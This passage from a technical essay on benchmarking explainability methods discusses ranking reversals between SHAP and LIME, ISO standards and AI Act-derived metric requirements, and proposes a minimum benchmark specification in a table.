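A leaderboard's ranking may not hold for a user's own models. In XAIB's example, SHAP did better on most metrics for a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with a boundary) trained on breast cancer data, while LIME did better on most for a neural network trained on noisy artificial data. Both the data and the model changed, so the example doesn't show which caused the reversal, but it does support letting users test methods on their own systems, as XAIB does. A benchmark needs both fixed cases for comparing research and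 an open interface for choosing a method in practice.

*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) describes an ISO technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, which names continuity, consistency and selectivity as key measurements of an explanation. A more recent technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers objectives and approaches for explainability. Such documents can give developers a common vocabulary and help them state whom an explanation is for, but they can make two infidelity scores comparable only if they also fix the perturbation, the data and a reference result.

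Sovrano and colleagues derived four requirements for metrics from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. A metric should help people assess risks to those affected, apply to every kind of AI system the law regulates, adapt to different users' goals, and be accessible and intelligible. As part of the last requirement, they object to results that nobody can reproduce because they depend on subjective evaluation. That objection is hard to reconcile with the proposal's requirement that users be able to interpret a system's output, which only a test with users can confirm. A test that counts users' correct predictions of the model's behaviour would be easier to reproduce than one based on their ratings. Adapting to different users' goals also conflicts with comparability, unless the benchmark fixes a separate test for each goal.

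### A minimum specification

A usable benchmark could start with one type of data and a few models. It would need at least the parts in this table, many of which already exist in separate projects.

| Part | Minimum requirement | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A stated claim for each metric to test, such as the effect of removing one feature | A formal framework from Shanklin and colleagues |
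| Data | One dataset with a known answer and one real dataset | Both, in OpenXAI |
| Models | Two types of model, each trained with several random seeds | Repeated training in BEExAI |
| Check on the models | Proof, by changing inputs, that each model uses the planted features | BAM and FunnyBirds |
| Forms of explanation | Attributions, rules and counterfactuals, with their own metrics and a shared prediction task | Two forms in XAIB; the shared task is missing |
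| Metrics | Two faithfulness metrics that remove features differently, plus stability, size and running time | Most of the metrics, in toolkits such as Quantus |
| Reference results | A small model with hand-calculated scores for every metric | Small tests of explanation methods in XAI-Units; an equivalent for metrics is missing |
| Baselines | Random, constant and, for images, edge-detector explanations | The first two in XAIB; edge filters in XAI-TRIS |
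| Tuning | Equal trials on development data and one run on hidden test data | Hidden test data in the EXACT prototype; equal trials are missing |
| Outside knowledge | A record of where knowledge enters, and some knowledge held back for testing | Missing |
| Reporting | Every score with its uncertainty, settings and software version | Partly, in the checklist by Sarpong and Commey |
| Test with people | Forward simulation or the real task, with a group that sees no explanations | Separate studies, such as the one by Colin and colleagues |

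The reference results would be the easiest missing part to supply. The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so a developer could add its scores to a toolkit's automatic tests in an afternoon. The test with people would take the most work, but it need not cover every method. A benchmark could include only explanations that beat the baselines on the computed metrics, plus a few that failed, to check whether people find any of the failed ones useful.
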